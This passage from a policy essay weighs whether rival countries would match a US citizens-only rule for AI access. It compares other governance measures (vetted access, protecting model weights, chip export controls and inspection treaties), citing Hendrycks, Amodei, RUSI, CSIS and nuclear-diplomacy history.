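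### What matching rules would show

If China or India answered an American citizens-only rule with one of its own, that would be good evidence that its government regarded AI as strategically important. It would not prove the strategic-weapon argument, though supporters might take it as proof, because governments also restrict many important things that are not like bombs. China's draft export list covers solar technology, and China matched American tariffs on ordinary goods in 2025. A government might also match a rule to gain something to bargain with or to avoid looking weak. Hatz cites work on the American-Soviet space race that found prestige can drive competition over technology.

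The evidence that denial works would be a growing gap in ability between the restricting country's models and everyone else's, not imitation by other countries. If the lag in cyber ability rose from six months to 18 after the United States closed its models, denial would look fairly effective. If the lag stayed at six months, American companies would have lost their foreign customers for very little benefit.

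Matching restrictions from China would make its progress harder to measure. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, the best open-weight model would soon look outdated. Researchers who tracked only open models could then conclude that China had fallen behind, even if its companies were improving as fast as ever and keeping the results within the country.

If China and India did not adopt matching rules, that would also be weak evidence that they don't consider AI vital. Even if both did, India could have no model that Americans would miss, and China could value foreign users more than secrecy.

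### Alternatives to a citizens-only rule

A government that accepts the first two steps of the strategic-weapon argument has several other ways to act on them. They would affect different people:

| | An American criminal | A British hospital's security team | A Chinese developer building a rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens-only rule | Keeps access | Loses access | Loses answers to train on, unless it uses false accounts |
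| Vetted access | Loses access if the vetting works | Can apply | Loses answers to train on, unless it passes the vetting |
| Protecting weights | Cannot steal the model | Keeps hosted access | Has to train its own model |
| Chip controls | Little effect | Little effect | Trains more slowly |
| Treaty with inspections | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Must keep to the agreed limits, if inspectors can check them |

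Vetted access has support on both sides of the argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend identity checks for dangerous uses, and Abiri and Kochenov in effect do too. Providers can withdraw access from anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. RUSI objects that nobody has agreed who should set the levels of access, on what published criteria, or how a rejected applicant can appeal. It suggests borrowing rules from computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. Vetting also covers only closed models, so it has to achieve its purpose before an open-weight model catches up.

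Protecting weights places almost no burden on the users of hosted models. Amodei wants security standards for weights to be compulsory. Hendrycks and his co-authors would settle for keeping out terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, because they think that stopping the most capable foreign intelligence services would take years and cause American companies to lose much of their foreign talent. If they are right, this measure would stop a small group from stealing a weapon, but it would not stop China.

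Chip controls are the closest equivalent to nuclear controls, and they can hurt friendly countries too. Under the Biden administration's 2025 rule, which never took full effect, India would have had a basic national allowance of about 50,000 H100-type chips until the end of 2027, or about 22,000 of the faster B200s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in India's position might jointly build their own AI systems. The rule also exempted published model weights, which gave developers a reason to publish.

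A treaty could bind all sides. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model because countries agreed on the rules and an independent agency's inspectors checked compliance. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that a ban on developing dangerous AI would be "toothless" without a way to verify it. The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that a rival might also refuse to join. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear work. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

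A narrower agreement might be possible sooner. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that countries could agree not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from giving terrorists such a model, and publication is much easier to detect than secret training. China's draft licence for releasing weights, if it becomes final, would give Beijing a legal tool for enforcing the agreement within China.
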